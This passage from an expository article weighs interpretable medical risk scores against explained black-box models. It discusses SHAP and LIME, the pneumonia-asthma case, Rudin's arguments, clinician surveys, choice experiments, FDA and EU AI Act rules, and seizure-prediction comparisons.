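| LIME, using only copies that differ in at most one finding | 40 | 40 |
| LIME, weighting all copies equally | 4 | 36 |

SHAP gives age a small share because most patients are over 60, so age does little to distinguish this patient from the average. The narrow version of LIME gives the findings equal importance because removing either one would lower the prediction from 50% to 10%. The wide version draws its copies at the hospital's rates and gives results close to SHAP's. The figures are all calculated correctly, but a doctor who saw only one row could draw the wrong conclusion about how the patient's age affects the prediction.

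The narrow version matches the black box near this patient, but it is also unreliable further away. Subtracting both contributions would give someone with neither finding a risk of 50 − 40 − 40 = −30%, whereas the black box predicts 10%.

The same difference arises even when the model is a risk score, because SHAP measures how a patient departs from the average, not how many points the rule assigns. If 90% of patients have a finding worth one point, and the items are unrelated, the SHAP value for a patient who has it is only 0.1 points, because patients average 0.9 points for that finding.

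### Evidence that explanations can be unfaithful

Much of the evidence on fidelity comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends such methods but summarises the evidence fairly. It cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks. A later study by Adebayo and others found that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on misleading patterns in its data.

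In Rudin's example of a husky photograph, the map of the evidence for the label "husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute". Both highlight the dog, so neither explains why the network preferred one label. Developers who show only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

Babic and colleagues also warn that altering a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, even one that conflicts with the original. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining several explanations to reduce the risk of misleading users. This could help when the explanations differ by chance, but averaging the rows for the invented black box would mix answers to different questions.

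### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who needed hospital care. Their models predicted the risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

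*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the researchers nevertheless rejected the networks. A less accurate model made of if-then rules had revealed a problem. One of its rules gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without that treatment.

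Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural network also learned the asthma rule, although nobody saw it there. They are probably right, because the logistic regression had learned it too. They knew how to correct the network for asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried more that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment and therefore appeared to be at low risk.

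Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. They fitted a generalised additive model, which works like a risk score with a smooth or stepped curve for each variable instead of a few points. Their model also included ten interactions between pairs of variables, each of which they could plot as a heat map. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause, because such patients may seek help sooner and receive more aggressive care.

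The project missed these patterns in the 1990s. The rules did not include chest pain or heart disease, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana. The logistic regression was readable at the time, but the researchers recognised only the asthma problem. A readable model helps only if someone examines each item and knows enough medicine to recognise a suspicious one.

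The curves also revealed a quirk in the heart rate records. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had apparently stored every normal rate as zero, so a model trained on these records could give strange predictions at a hospital that entered the actual rates.

### Why reading a model does not remove the error

The asthma error came from the treatment patients had received, so any accurate model could learn it, readable or not. An ordinary test on held-out patients would not reveal it, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. A corrected model would probably look slightly less accurate on those patients.

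The advantage of a readable model is that people can find the item and change it. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But experts have to choose how far to raise it, because the records contain little or no information about what happens to asthmatics without intensive treatment.

RiskSLIM's ban on negative points for known risk factors would only partly solve the problem. If asthma would otherwise get negative points, the ban will usually result in zero points. The score would then treat asthmatics like other patients with the same findings and still understate the risk they would face without intensive care. A score that never considered asthma would have the same fault, and no suspicious item would draw attention to it.

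Whether the original prediction is wrong depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unedited model as suitable for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs a different prediction. Some critics conclude that the project needed a clearer definition of what its data could predict more than it needed a readable model. That is a fair point, but the researchers noticed the mismatch because of a readable rule.

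### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin, who co-developed RiskSLIM, argues that explanations are the wrong solution for decisions with serious consequences. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An explanation that differs from the black box is sometimes wrong.
2. An explanation that never differs from it makes the black box redundant.
3. People must be able to trace errors in high-stakes decisions.
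4. A readable model with equal accuracy usually exists.
5. People should therefore use the readable model.

#### Can an imperfect explanation be useful?

Hatherley and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a diagnosis. If an explanation helps a doctor predict how a different blood pressure would change the black box's output, the doctor has learned something about the system.

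Rudin replies that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models reach their predictions in the same way. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than on race itself. In that case, a model based on race could reproduce many of COMPAS's predictions and still be a false explanation of how COMPAS works.

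Doctors use many tests that are wrong more than 10% of the time, so the claim that a 10% error rate makes explanations untrustworthy is too strong. But researchers can compare a test with the patient's true condition, while an explanation of a black box is much harder to check because nobody has a readable record of the true reasons for its output. Post-hoc explanations are therefore better for suggesting what to investigate than for justifying a decision about one patient.

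#### Does an exact explanation replace the model?

An explanation can be exact for one patient and still be no substitute for the whole model. In the five-item sleep apnoea score, a 65-year-old man with hypertension and a BMI of 41 has 12 points. Knowing that he is male and has hypertension is enough to prove that he screens positive, whatever his age and BMI. This explanation always matches the score's result, but it covers only men with hypertension.

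*No silver bullet* calls for explanations that are correct and contain nothing unnecessary, for both readable models and black boxes. People who inspect a readable model often list more findings than the prediction requires. A computer can quickly find a minimal set of findings for a decision tree, but this can be very slow for a large network.

Rudin's paper gives a similar example, in which a bank could use hundreds of rules for refusing loans and show each rejected applicant one rule that applied. Rudin counts this as interpretable because the rule comes from the model's actual calculation. The redundancy argument therefore counts against a second model that imitates the black box for everyone, but it does not rule out every exact explanation of a complex model.

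#### Is it necessary to trace errors?

Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors used aspirin for pain for decades before researchers discovered how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Trials gave doctors better reasons to use or reject treatments than plausible theories did. On this view, a black box that has passed careful trials deserves more trust than an interpretable model that has not.

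Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations give a false sense of understanding and can make errors harder to investigate, but they conclude that regulators should test black boxes without demanding explanations. They make an exception for decisions such as who receives scarce dialysis, where fairness may require a readable rule even if it is less accurate.

In reply, Rudin points to errors that a good average result can hide. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, 73% of completed forms contain at least one. For a five-item score, the figure is 5%, and a doctor can check all five entries in seconds. A doctor can also see what a readable score leaves out. For example, 2HELPS2B has no item for the type of brain injury, so a doctor who notices this can take the injury into account separately.

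Trials and readability help catch different mistakes. A trial can show that a model helps patients on average, while a readable calculation lets people notice that someone entered the wrong age. Reading a model can also reveal some dangers before any patient is put at risk. A trial of the pneumonia model might have detected the asthma error only after doctors had sent patients with asthma home.

#### Does an equally accurate readable model exist?

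Rudin's theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost equally accurate on a given problem. This set can be large when data are limited, and a larger, more varied set is more likely to contain a simple model. Rudin therefore expects readable models to exist in many fields, but does not claim to prove that one always does.

Critics doubt that Rudin's claim applies to every kind of data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* notes that readable methods cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average results. Babic and colleagues expect the largest losses of accuracy with images and genetic sequences. The claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, which are the data that risk scores use. Comparisons between these scores and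 deep networks can show how often it holds in practice.

Researchers may also fail to find a suitable model even if one exists. Rudin admits that interpretable models can require harder computation and more expert time, but argues that avoiding flawed decisions is worth the extra effort. Her argument is more convincing for a score that thousands of hospitals will use than for a small project in one clinic.

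#### What follows if the readable model is less accurate?

If two models are equally accurate and practical, there is a strong case for choosing the readable one. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes uses when a readable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require developers to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

The argument does not determine how much accuracy a hospital should give up if a black box is more accurate. To decide, the hospital needs to know how many more patients the black box would help and whether staff would notice its mistakes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical systems that lack explanations. Hatherley and colleagues' defence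 is most relevant when a black box is clearly the most accurate option, because an imperfect explanation may then be better than none. Finding out whether explanations help clinicians requires experiments.

### When the points mislead

A score can be easy to calculate and still give a false impression of its items. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on which other variables a model includes. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how:

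| Group | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 72 of 900 (8%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| Under 65 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Everyone | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |

In each age group, vaccinated people have half the flu risk of unvaccinated people. But older people are more likely both to be vaccinated and to catch flu, so vaccinated people have a higher rate overall. A risk score that omits age could therefore add points for vaccination, while one that includes age could subtract them. Both calculations would be easy to follow, and the score without age might even be well calibrated.

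A strict limit on the number of items makes such reversals more likely, because it may exclude the variable that would have corrected them. Points show how a finding changes the prediction when the other items in the score stay the same, but they do not rank causes.

This also matters when experts choose among equally accurate scores. If they pick the one that matches their beliefs about causes and then treat it as evidence for those beliefs, their reasoning is circular.

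### A table too large to hold in mind

The 15-variable intensive care score from Zhu and colleagues has dozens of point values. A patient over 80 gets 13 points, metastatic cancer adds 10 and a ventilator adds 9. If the other rows add nothing, the total is 32 and the predicted risk of death is 2.1%. The predicted risk reaches 50% at 67 points.

A doctor can check this calculation by looking up 15 rows and adding the results, and can inspect each row. But a person cannot contemplate the entire model at once, and few could remember the whole table or predict how several changes would affect the risk. Lipton's account of simulatability allows for this difference, since a model can be large even when the calculation for one case is short.

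Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission is much larger, with 4,456 terms. They call it intelligible because each term has its own graph and the computer can sort the terms by their effect on a patient's predicted risk. For one patient, the model predicted a 93.3% risk of readmission within 30 days. The six largest terms, led by the number of earlier hospital stays, together raise the log odds by about 1.5. Raising the risk from the average of 8.9% to 93.3% takes an increase of about 5, so the six terms account for only about 30% of that increase.

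This list uses the model's real terms, unlike a LIME explanation, but anyone who reads only the six graphs still misses most of the reasons for the prediction. A doctor can check much more of a five-item score than of this model, although both are called "interpretable".

### A readable sum with an unreadable input

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read EEGs and enters its findings into 2HELPS2B. A patient has one point, for an estimated seizure risk of 12%. If the network then mistakes muscle activity for BIRDs, which are bursts of fast rhythmic waves worth two points, the total becomes three and the estimated risk rises to 50%. The addition is correct and BIRDs are listed on the score sheet as the reason, but the patient never had them.

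Networks that read medical images can rely on details unrelated to the patient's body. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of equipment. If such a network supplied an item in a risk score, the score would treat information about the equipment as a medical finding.

Lipton's definition of decomposability excludes a model whose inputs people cannot understand. In this example, the item has a clear meaning, and a trained neurologist can check the recording for BIRDs. A hospital that bought the network because it had no such expert could not do this. If the network supplied only an "EEG danger level" from 0 to 5, even an expert would have nothing specific to verify.

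Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a new image with typical examples, or prototypes, from the training data. A bird classifier, for instance, might compare a bird's head and throat with those of a known sparrow and add up the similarities. This makes the last step readable, and the prototypes are part of the calculation itself. But the network still has to compute how similar two image parts are, and a person cannot follow that computation as they could follow the points in a score.

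## What clinicians want from a prediction model

In most surveys that cover only readability, clinicians prefer a model they can read, as advocates of risk scores often say. Their preferences shift when the readable model is less accurate, and people who like an explanation do not always make better decisions with it.

### Practical reasons for a readable score

Clinicians have several practical uses for a readable score, but some of them depend more on good testing or a clear display:

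| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Estimating a risk without a computer | A short score with small whole-number points |
| Spotting a wrong input | A short, visible list of inputs |
| Allowing for a fact the model lacks | Knowing which facts the model uses and how much each counts |
| Explaining a risk to a patient | A well-calibrated risk, and sometimes the reasons for it |
| Answering for an error | A record of the inputs and the result, and evidence from testing |

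If a clerk enters a heart-pump patient's age as 48 instead of 68, the FasterRisk score for these patients drops by three points, and a doctor can see this from the table. Entering 86 instead of 68 would change nothing, because everyone aged 67 or over gets three points. With a black box that displays its inputs, the doctor could also notice the wrong age, and could see its effect by running the model again with the right one. It matters most here that the list of inputs is short enough to check.

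Readability matters more when a doctor has information that the model does not use. The heart-pump score has no item for frailty, so a surgeon with an unusually frail patient can infer that the predicted risk is probably too low. A black box that uses the whole medical record may already account for frailty through weight loss or earlier falls, in which case a surgeon who raised its estimate would count frailty twice. Even with the score, the surgeon has to guess how much to raise the estimate.

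A patient deciding about surgery mainly needs the stated risk to be accurate, which is checked through validation. A points-based score can help the doctor explain how the risk was calculated, as long as neither of them mistakes the items for causes. After an error, a hospital can recalculate the score from the patient's notes without the supplier's help. With a black box, it needs a stored record of the inputs, the output and the model version. The choice between the two doesn't determine who is responsible for the error.

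### When a computer does the sum

Hospital records systems can calculate a score automatically from data they already hold. In that case, whole-number points save no work, and the hospital could just as easily run a longer model with decimal coefficients. For seizures, that could be the 29-coefficient regression, which ranked patients a little better than 2HELPS2B.

A short model saves work when a person has to supply the inputs, even if a computer adds up the points. For 2HELPS2B, an expert must first read the EEG, and a longer model could require the expert to look for more patterns. The case for few items is therefore stronger than the case for easy arithmetic, at least in hospitals with working computers.

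Adding points by hand also introduces errors. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that weights such as 5 and −3 may lead to mistakes under time pressure, though they did not measure how often. Overlooking the five-point item in the heart-pump score can lower the predicted risk of death from 59.0% to 18.8%. Calculating the score by computer would prevent addition errors but would not detect an item left blank by mistake.

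Clinicians may not use a score even if it is easy to use. Medical journals publish far more risk scores than hospitals adopt. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues attribute the poor uptake of complex models to inputs that are not always available and the need for special software, but these cannot be the main reasons a five-item score goes unused. Such a score may never have been externally validated, or its result may not lead to any particular action. Even an adopted score may change little, as in Texas, where doctors kept recording low-risk patients' EEGs for much longer than the score recommended.

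### What clinicians say

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), an early interview study, found that clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The researchers interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had seemed safe, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a triage system that put an apparently well patient in a high-risk category. They then asked each clinician what they would want to know.

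The clinicians wanted to see which variables had led to the alarm, so they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked and how certain its predictions were. Explanations based on similar past patients did not appeal to them in an emergency. They accepted that no model would be perfect, and would tolerate weak performance if they understood the reason. All ten said that their continued use of the tool would depend on whether its predictions remained accurate for their own patients.

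A risk score could meet several of these wishes, but so could a well-documented black box with a good display. Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed a small sample of people who already knew about machine learning tools. Because the researchers were exploring what "explainable" meant to clinicians, the interviews do not show how common each view is.

Larger surveys also find that clinicians like explanations. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and others, 88% preferred explainable AI. However, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, the physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it. Those who preferred explainable AI might still choose a black box whenever it is more accurate.

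In a 2023 study by Wysocki and colleagues, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of the health professionals considered it important to know how much each finding contributed to a prediction. Knowing the model's uncertainty drew the most "strongly agree" answers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants cared significantly less about the mathematical principles behind the model. A doctor may want to know that low blood pressure raised a patient's risk without being interested in the logistic function.

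In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, most clinicians did not particularly want to understand the algorithm if it was highly accurate. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because doctors already have too much to take in. Another compared the software to experienced doctors, who also rely partly on instinct. A few disagreed and thought explanations would help them learn an algorithm's weaknesses.

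German medical students were similarly divided in *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* (2024). Some would rely on scientific proof that a system was accurate, while others felt they had to understand its advice before applying it to a patient. Both groups saw their approach as part of a doctor's duty to the patient. Mingels and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians what developers should report about decision-support systems. The clinicians emphasised training data and performance, both of which developers can report without making the model readable.

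None of these studies asked clinicians to choose between a points table and an explained black box. The 18 clinicians who reviewed AgentScore's checklists came closer to that choice because they compared actual scores, but both options were readable. They judged the one-point-per-item checklist easier to apply at the bedside in 71% of 72 comparisons and preferred to deploy it in 81%. The statistical tests seem to treat the 72 comparisons as independent, although each clinician made four of them, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

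### Putting a price on an explanation

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between pairs of imaginary products, and researchers infer from those choices how much people value each feature. *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* (Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals, about half of them radiation therapists. Each participant made 12 choices between systems that outline healthy organs on a scan so that the treatment can avoid them. The systems differed in precision, explanation, automation, integration with other software and planning time.

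The team converted the preference for each feature into minutes of planning time per patient. A value of 59, for example, means that the average respondent would accept 59 more minutes of planning to get that feature.

| Feature | Value in minutes |
|---|---|
| Basic explanation instead of none | 59 |
| In-depth explanation instead of none | 56 |
| Better precision than manual outlining | 43 |
| Integration with existing software | 38 |
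| Working without a clinician's sign-off | −32 |
| Worse precision than manual outlining | −111 |

The respondents valued a basic explanation slightly more than an improvement in precision, though the difference of 16 minutes is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The 59 minutes gained from a basic explanation did not offset the 111 minutes lost from worse precision, leaving a net loss of 52 minutes. Respondents valued a more detailed explanation, covering the algorithm and its data sources, no more than a basic one.

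These averages combine two groups that Lewandowska and colleagues identified. The larger one, about 74% of the respondents, would reject a less precise system even if it came with an explanation. The other 26% would, by the published estimates, accept lower precision in exchange for an in-depth explanation. The group sizes are rough because there were only 82 respondents. The sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions about AI, because participation was voluntary and unpaid.

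Studies often summarise such results as relative importance. For each feature, researchers divide the difference in value between its best and worst versions by the sum of these differences across all features. In the main estimates from the Australian experiment, accuracy accounts for 44% of the total and explanation for 14%. This ranking depends on which options the researchers included. If the experiment had never offered a system with worse precision, and the other estimates had stayed the same, accuracy would have accounted for 16% and explanation for 20%.

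*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes two findings that conflict. Dermatology patients in one experiment gave explainability a relative importance of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%, whereas people in Britain who had to choose between accuracy and explanation strongly favoured accuracy. The conflict may partly arise because relative importance depends on how far accuracy varied in the experiment. Without knowing that range, readers cannot tell from the percentages how much accuracy patients would give up for an explanation.

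*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, an August 2026 systematic review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, covers 28 choice experiments in health care. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. Only seven of the studies included health professionals, and only three of those tested explainability. Effectiveness ranked first in all three. In the other four, the professionals cared most about practical matters such as response time or how they would interact with the system.

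### Citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry

In health care, the patient bears most of the cost of a wrong prediction. In February 2019, van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries of 18 people each, chosen to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They then voted on three imaginary systems in four situations:

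| Situation | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For stroke diagnosis, 86% of the jurors chose the system that gave no explanations, and 92% chose it for kidney matching. They reasoned that accurate decisions would save lives and waste fewer organs, and that stroke patients seldom ask how their doctor made the diagnosis. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," one group said about kidney matching. Jurors wanted explanations for job applicants partly because a rejected applicant could use one to do better next time.

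For kidney matching, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was fairly or very important for a patient to receive an explanation, yet all but three voted for the system that gave none. Some also worried about who would be responsible for a fatal mistake and about doctors losing their skills by relying on the machine.

The contrast between health care and the other situations may partly reflect the choice of witnesses, which could have made accuracy seem more urgent in the medical cases. The health care witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For jobs and criminal justice, the juries heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, but not from the people who would be assessed.

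The juries also had to accept that a better explanation meant lower accuracy. Participants in the experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) were told that this is often true in practice. The results show what people would choose if they faced that trade-off, but they are not evidence against a readable score that predicts as well as the alternatives. Van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models sometimes do.

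Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which American adults chose between imaginary medical visits. Accuracy again mattered more to them than any other feature. They also favoured systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and visits with a clinician present. They were about 12% more likely to prefer a visit when told that the training data represented the US population than when told nothing about the data (EndoAI, 2026). These features concern testing and supervision, so a hospital could offer all of them with a black box.

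### Readable models and missed mistakes

A readable model should help people notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who used a model to help them estimate New York apartment prices.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could read the coefficients, while the other half saw only the predicted price. Another group had no model. The two models made identical predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

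The readable two-input model resembles a risk score in having few inputs and rounded coefficients. People who saw it were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-input black box, but they followed it no more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but worse estimates than the model alone.

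The experimenters chose the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the models would overprice it. The models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those shown a black-box model. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

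The next experiment changed the order of events. Participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and could then revise their estimates. The team measured how far they moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box. But people with readable models corrected mistakes better than in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

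Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments. In the final experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and for this group the disadvantage of the readable models nearly disappeared. A hospital could try the same two remedies by having doctors record their own estimate first and by flagging patients with rare combinations of findings.

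The experiments on apartment prices show that understanding a formula does not automatically make people better at spotting its errors. This matters for the freedom to override a model, which helps only if people override it in the right cases. However, pricing apartments is very different from medicine, and a neurologist would know far more about EEG patterns than these participants knew about apartments.

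### Explanations tested on clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, they showed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to receive explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

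*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided accuracy when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

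The explanations in this study were image-based, so the result is stronger evidence against post-hoc explanation than against readable scores. If a model wrongly favoured pneumonia in everyone over 80, a highlighted region on an X-ray could not show that rule, but a points table would have a line for it. Clinicians might still miss that line, as participants in the apartment study missed the bathrooms. Neither Jabbour's team nor Poursabzi-Sangdeh's tested this by giving clinicians a flawed risk score.

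Clinicians tend to find explanations useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of 51 studies, found 22 assessments of whether clinicians considered explanations useful, of which 20 were positive. However, persuasive explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, a danger that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls the "white box paradox".

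Explanations may still help doctors judge when to be confident. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that compared several kinds of explanation for diagnosing skin conditions, including heat maps, similar images and plain-language accounts written by a large language model. The plain-language accounts did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but Digital Health Insights reports that the physicians' confidence better matched their performance. This could matter because a doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test.

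The claim that readable scores lead to better decisions rests mostly on argument, because no one has yet run the experiment that would test it. Researchers would give one group of clinicians a risk score and another an equally accurate black box, with a few wrong inputs and unusual patients among the cases. They would then measure the clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions.

### What American and European rules require

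American law gives developers a reason to show clinicians how their software works. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on it. It also must not analyse medical images or signals.

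A short points table makes it easy to review the basis of a patient's result, but the law does not require a model that people can calculate by hand. In its guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA asks for a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it, the results of testing and any important missing inputs. A developer could provide all this for a fairly complex model, though each patient's result would be harder to review.

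Readability does not guarantee an exemption either. A calculator might qualify if a neurologist enters the EEG findings, but a program that reads the raw EEG would not qualify, even if it only does a simple sum at the end, because it analyses a signal. The FDA also considers urgent alarms, like the one in the Toronto interviews, to be outside the exemption because clinicians have no time to review the reasons. In 2022 the FDA considered software that gives a risk score for a specific disease to be a device. Its revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

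The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or override its output.

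*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the Act as requiring every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning to users. The wording of these two articles is less demanding, and a black box with good instructions, clear output and a way to override it might comply. The experiments with biased models and apartment prices suggest that the oversight duty will be hard to fulfil, because people often fail to correct a model's mistakes even when they can see how it reached its predictions.

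Article 86 gives a separate right to an explanation to people whom certain high-risk systems significantly and adversely affect. The right applies to listed uses, including emergency patient triage, but not to medical devices in general. The hospital would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would be easier with a score than with a large network. A points table printed on a card is not a machine-based system, so the Act does not cover it. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that applies the same table.

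The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. A month later it proposed that they no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would leave the details to the EU's separate rules for those devices.

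## Whether deep networks predict better

Whether deep networks predict better depends on the kind of data. When experts have already coded a patient's condition as a few dozen findings, a short score can predict nearly as well as a neural network. Machine-learned models have a clearer lead on hospital wards, where nurses measure the same vital signs repeatedly, but there they have mostly been compared with hand-built scores. A network can also use information in scans and other raw signals that a points table cannot take as input.

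### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a deep network and a risk score uses the same patients and inputs for both. Otherwise, the better result may come from easier cases or an extra blood test. Researchers also have to put as much work into the simple model as into the complex one, which means choosing its cut-offs and points on the same training data. Showing that a deep network outperforms a score written by a committee decades ago reveals little about how well the best short score could predict. A good comparison reports calibration as well as AUC, and tests both models at hospitals that supplied no training data.

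Many comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression have been poorly designed. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covered 71 studies, 79% of which did not address calibration. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning had an advantage roughly equivalent to raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent lead at the time may therefore have come from weak study design. The review is now old. It also does not show how short scores would have performed, because its regressions had decimal coefficients and no strict limit on size.

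### A neural network on the seizure data

Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) met most of these conditions in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*. They had 7,716 continuous EEG recordings from three American hospital centres and gave three methods the same 40 or so inputs, nearly all of them coded findings. They trained the models on 4,629 recordings and compared them on the other 3,087, where 15.5% of patients had a seizure.

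The neural network had layers of 256, 128, 128 and 64 units, and about 68,000 coefficients and intercepts. The team tried larger and smaller networks, but none did better on the recordings set aside for tuning. The second method was an elastic net, which tuning turned into ridge regression, so it kept every input. The third was RiskSLIM, which returned exactly the six items and points of 2HELPS2B.

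| | Neural network | Ridge regression | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Patients with a predicted risk under 5% | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Share of these who had no seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| AUC with findings from the first hour only | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The score's AUC was lower than the other two by a small but statistically significant amount. The differences in calibration were not significant, but the team measured calibration over only three broad risk bands, which can hide errors within a band. The last row comes from a simulation because the database did not record when each finding appeared. The team used the timing of findings in another 1,071 patients to estimate which findings a reader would have seen in the first hour.

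Although the network could combine findings freely, its AUC was only 0.01 higher than the ridge regression's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Struck and colleagues conclude that other machine-learning methods are unlikely to do much better with these inputs, and that progress will require new inputs.

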